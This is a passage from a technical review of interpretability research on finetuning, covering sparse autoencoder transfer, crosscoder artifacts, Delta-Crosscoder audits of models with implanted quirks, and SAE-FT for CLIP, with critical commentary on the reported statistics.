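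The old dictionary reconstructed a few unusually long activation vectors very badly. These made up less than 1% of the total and came mostly from line breaks and the marker at the start of a text. Kissane and colleagues left them out of the main comparison. Training the Mistral dictionary on another 5 million tokens largely fixed the problem, compared with the 800 million needed to train one from scratch.

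The other failure was Gemma v1 2B, where the base dictionary raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12. This chat model's weights are unusually far from those of its base model. Whether a dictionary carries over therefore depends on how much finetuning changed the model, so researchers have to test each pair.

A dictionary that transfers well between base and chat models can still miss an important change. Most of the test text was general web text, on which base and chat models behave similarly. Kissane and colleagues ask why chat models refuse some requests that base models don't, if their activations are so similar. A few features active only on such requests would hardly affect the average loss.

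### Similar activations, different latents

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, reports that small changes in activations can hide large changes in latents. Chopra finetuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small language model that was already instruction-tuned. One learned MultiNLI, one learned school mathematics problems, one learned to handle harmful requests and one learned to call software tools. Chopra then ran test texts through the model before and after each finetuning, using a frozen dictionary of 262,144 latents, and compared the results by cosine similarity. At layer 22 of 26, the similarities were:

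| Finetuning task | Raw activations | Latent activations |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls | 0.976 | 0.873 |

At layer 7, the MultiNLI model's raw similarity was 0.996 and its latent similarity was 0.874, so both measures showed less change in the earlier layer. Chopra concludes that stable activations hide a large change in meaning.

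But a cosine of 0.960 isn't as close to 1 as it sounds. Two vectors of equal length with this cosine differ by $\sqrt{2-2\times 0.960}$, or about 28% of their length. The activations of a language model may also share a large component that is the same for every text. If that component makes up a share $p$ of the squared length and finetuning leaves it alone, the raw cosine is

$$p+(1-p)\,c ,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the remaining parts. With $p=0.9$, a raw cosine of 0.960 corresponds to $c=0.6$, which is close to the latent figure. The autoencoder subtracts a constant vector before it computes its latents, so it may remove much of this shared component. Subtracting the average activation before computing the raw cosine would show how much of the gap this explains.

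Thresholding alone can produce a gap. The autoencoders in this study set a latent to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold, and otherwise pass the input on in full. Suppose two latents have a threshold of 1 and finetuning changes their inputs from (1.05, 0.95) to (0.95, 1.05). The cosine between the inputs before and after finetuning is 0.995. But the activations change from (1.05, 0) to (0, 1.05), so a different latent is active and the cosine between the activations is 0.

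This example is extreme because both latents start next to the threshold. In a real text, many active latents should be well above it, so a small change wouldn't switch them off. If all active latents were equally strong, a cosine of 0.557 would mean that about 44% of them had been replaced.

Chopra does not report the natural control, which is to change the original activations by the same amount in random directions and measure how far latent similarity falls. A random change might have little effect, because in the model's 1,152 dimensions a change of 28% of the activation's length moves it by only about 0.8% of that length along any one direction. If latent similarity stayed high, that would support the view that finetuning moves activations along directions that matter for the dictionary. A stricter control would shuffle the actual changes among the texts, which keeps their directions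 but breaks their link to each text's meaning.

Among the four tasks, training on harmful requests changed the raw activations slightly less than training on tool calls did, but changed the latents much more. So the size of the raw change doesn't fully determine the change in latents. The comparison is rough, because each model was tested on different texts, and the tool-calling model had only 50 training examples and 13 test examples.

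### Disturbed features with no link to the task

Chopra also reports that finetuning disturbed features unrelated to the task. To find them, Chopra computed the main directions in which activations had changed, pushed the original activations along the most disruptive of these, and recorded the ten latents that switched on or off most often for each direction. A language model then sorted written descriptions of the latents into seven categories. Latents related to computer code made up 40% of the switched latents at layer 22 after training on MultiNLI and 25% after training on mathematics, although neither task involves programming.

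These percentages are four latents out of ten and five out of twenty. They also lack a baseline for how many of the dictionary's latents concern code. If a quarter of all easily switched latents concern code, the figure for mathematics is no higher than expected by chance. The results also depend on dictionary size. For tool calls at layer 22, 42.5% of latents had no apparent link to any assistant skill in the smallest dictionary, compared with 12% in the largest.

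The paper also claims that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mostly affects early layers, based on 30 latents switching at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the method records ten latents per direction, so these counts only mean that three directions met the criterion at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Measured by latent similarity, safety training changed layer 7 slightly less than training on MultiNLI or mathematics did (0.898, compared with 0.874 and 0.894).

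All four models were trained to predict text and had no classification head, so the study provides little evidence about neural collapse. Its results fit the earlier finding that language models keep a lot of variation within each token class, because a change that is small relative to that variation could still alter which latents are active.

### Latents that only seem new

Crosscoders promised a direct list of the features that finetuning adds. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that many of the entries can be false. They trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B with the usual sparsity penalty, which for each latent is proportional to

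$$z_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{pre}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|\right).$$

The crosscoder had 3,176 latents whose vectors for the base model had almost no length. Earlier work had interpreted such "chat-only" latents as concepts learned during finetuning.

The penalty can create them in two ways. If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink its base direction to zero, just as it makes an ordinary autoencoder leave out weak features. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. The concept then remains in the base model's reconstruction error.

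They call the other problem latent decoupling. Suppose a concept is equally strong in both models. The crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent, or with one latent for the base model and another for the chat model. The two options reconstruct the activations equally well, and the penalty is the same too:

$$z\left(\|d^{\text{pre}}\|+\|d^{\text{ft}}\|\right)=z\left(\|d^{\text{pre}}\|+0\right)+z\left(0+\|d^{\text{ft}}\|\right).$$

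Nothing in the objective favours the shared latent, so a concept that both models have can appear as a chat-only latent.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues find the multiple of a latent's chat direction that best reconstructs each model's activations. The ratio of the base model's multiple to the chat model's is near 0 if only the chat model has the concept and near 1 if both have it equally. Applying this test to the base model's reconstruction error reveals complete shrinkage, and applying it to the reconstruction reveals decoupling. Most of the chat-only latents failed the test.

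A different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, largely solved the problem. It works like TopK but selects the strongest latent activations across a whole batch of inputs. A concept split between two latents takes up two of the limited number of selected activations instead of one, so training discourages the split. Most of the remaining chat-only latents passed the test, including latents for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several kinds of request that the model refuses.

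These latents also affected the model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues ranked 3,176 latents by how strongly they favoured the chat model, then added either the top or the bottom half to the base model's activations. They passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's. Over the first nine tokens of a reply, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half 6%. With the original penalty, the same ranking did not pick out the important latents.

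The original crosscoder also contained 109 pairs in which a chat-only and a base-only latent pointed in nearly the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different texts. Some concepts may therefore keep their direction during finetuning while the model starts to use them in new situations. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish such a concept from one that finetuning created.

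### Changes that a crosscoder overlooks

Crosscoders can also miss real changes. BatchTopK favours shared latents because it ranks each latent by its total value across both models. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is chosen over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the finetuned model alone. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserve part of the dictionary for each model. On artificial data with known features, this method found more of the features that only one model had, but it usually also mislabelled more shared features as exclusive. They argue that in a safety audit a missed feature is worse than a false alarm.

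The problem is worst when finetuning has a narrow purpose, such as teaching a model one false fact. The resulting change in activations may be small and rare, so it contributes little to the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a loss for the difference between the two models:

$$\Big\|\left(h^{\text{ft}}-h^{\text{pre}}\right)-\sum_{j\in U}z_j\left(d_j^{\text{ft}}-d_j^{\text{pre}}\right)\Big\|^2 ,$$

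where $U$ is a set of latents reserved for differences. Like subtracting class means before training an autoencoder, this removes the part that would otherwise dominate the objective.

They tested the method on ten models finetuned to have a known peculiarity, such as a false belief or a secret word. They examined the three latents that differed most before and after finetuning, and found some that strengthened or suppressed the peculiarity when added or subtracted. Ordinary crosscoders did not find latents with comparable effects. But the researchers knew what each model had learned, which makes it easier to recognise the right latent than it would be in an audit for unknown changes.

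### Encouraging one class per feature

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also tried to control sparse features during finetuning. In *Beyond Interpretability*, they finetune on class labels as usual, but replace negative entries of the representation with zero before passing it to the classifier. Normally, rotating the representations and classifier together doesn't change any prediction, so individual entries needn't mean anything. Replacing negative entries with zero breaks this symmetry and encourages each entry to respond to fewer kinds of image.

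They pretrained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100 without labels and finetuned it on different shares of the labelled images. Accuracy on new images was:

| Labelled images used | Ordinary finetuning | Non-negative finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49.2% | 52.9% |
| 20% | 60.8% | 62.8% |
| 50% | 72.2% | 73.9% |
| 100% | 75.6% | 76.1% |

The non-negative network's advantage was largest with the fewest labels. In that setting, it was less accurate on its training images than ordinary finetuning (83.6% against 88.5%), which suggests that it memorised less. When 60% of the training labels were random, it reached 57.6% accuracy, compared with 52.7% for ordinary finetuning.

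It is less clear that the method preserves features. Zhang and colleagues measure an entry's monosemanticity by taking the images that activate it and finding the share that belong to the most common class among them. After finetuning on 20% of the images, this share was 18.4% with the new step and 2.1% without it. But the pretrained network scored 1.0%, which is chance level for 100 classes, so finetuning created most of this class structure. Collapse would also raise the score, just as it makes a sparse autoencoder's latents look monosemantic.

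For language models, Zhang and colleagues designed a sparse version of LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains small added matrices. They finetuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to classify the sentiment of film reviews and checked whether it still answered harmful requests safely. Its automated harm score (lower is better) was 4.83 before finetuning, 7.90 after ordinary LoRA and 3.53 after the sparse version. The sparse version also classified the reviews more accurately (94.8% against 92.8%). When they finetuned on general instructions instead, the harm scores were nearly equal (6.12 and 6.04). They used the number of zeros among the activations as a proxy for monosemanticity, so the study doesn't show that clearer features caused the improvement.

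### Keeping CLIP's features during finetuning

Morelli and colleagues' method, SAE-FT, uses a sparse autoencoder more directly. They train the autoencoder on the original CLIP model, freeze the autoencoder, and add two penalties to the finetuning loss. One discourages changes to the representation that the autoencoder's latents can't express. The other discourages activating latents that were inactive for the same image in the original model. The network can still strengthen or weaken latents that were already active. In one example, the original model mistook a pirate ship for a schooner. SAE-FT corrected this by strengthening the "pirate ship" latent and weakening the "schooner" latent without removing it.

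The table compares the method with alternatives. The last column averages accuracy over four altered versions of the ImageNet test, including sketches and artworks:

| Model | CKA with original | Unexplained variance | Latents kept | ImageNet | Altered tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 100% | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary finetuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 19% | 81.3% | 59.1% |
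| Averaged weights | 0.83 | 0.65 | 43% | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| Distance penalty | 1.00 | 0.23 | 67% | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | 0.99 | 0.25 | 78% | 82.9% | 64.6% |

SAE-FT improved accuracy on the altered tests by 5.5 points over ordinary finetuning. But the distance penalty, which discourages each representation from moving from its original position, did almost as well without a dictionary. Most of the improvement therefore comes from limiting how far the representations move, as Morelli and colleagues acknowledge. SAE-FT had a clearer advantage on photographs from wildlife cameras at new locations, scoring 38.1 against the distance penalty's 34.7 on a measure of accuracy averaged over species. The original CLIP model does poorly on these photographs, so staying close to it is less useful. SAE-FT's results varied by about 1.6 points across three runs.

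SAE-FT also kept more latents active, but this measurement used the same dictionary as the training penalty. A dictionary trained separately on the original model would give a fairer test.

The distance penalty results also suggest that classification can become more accurate without much tighter classes. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 68.3% to 82.8%, slightly higher than with ordinary finetuning. With a CKA of 1.00, the representations kept almost exactly their original arrangement, so the classes can't have become much tighter relative to the distances between them. However, only 67% of the latents stayed active, so even a small change in the representations can alter which latents are active in a frozen dictionary.
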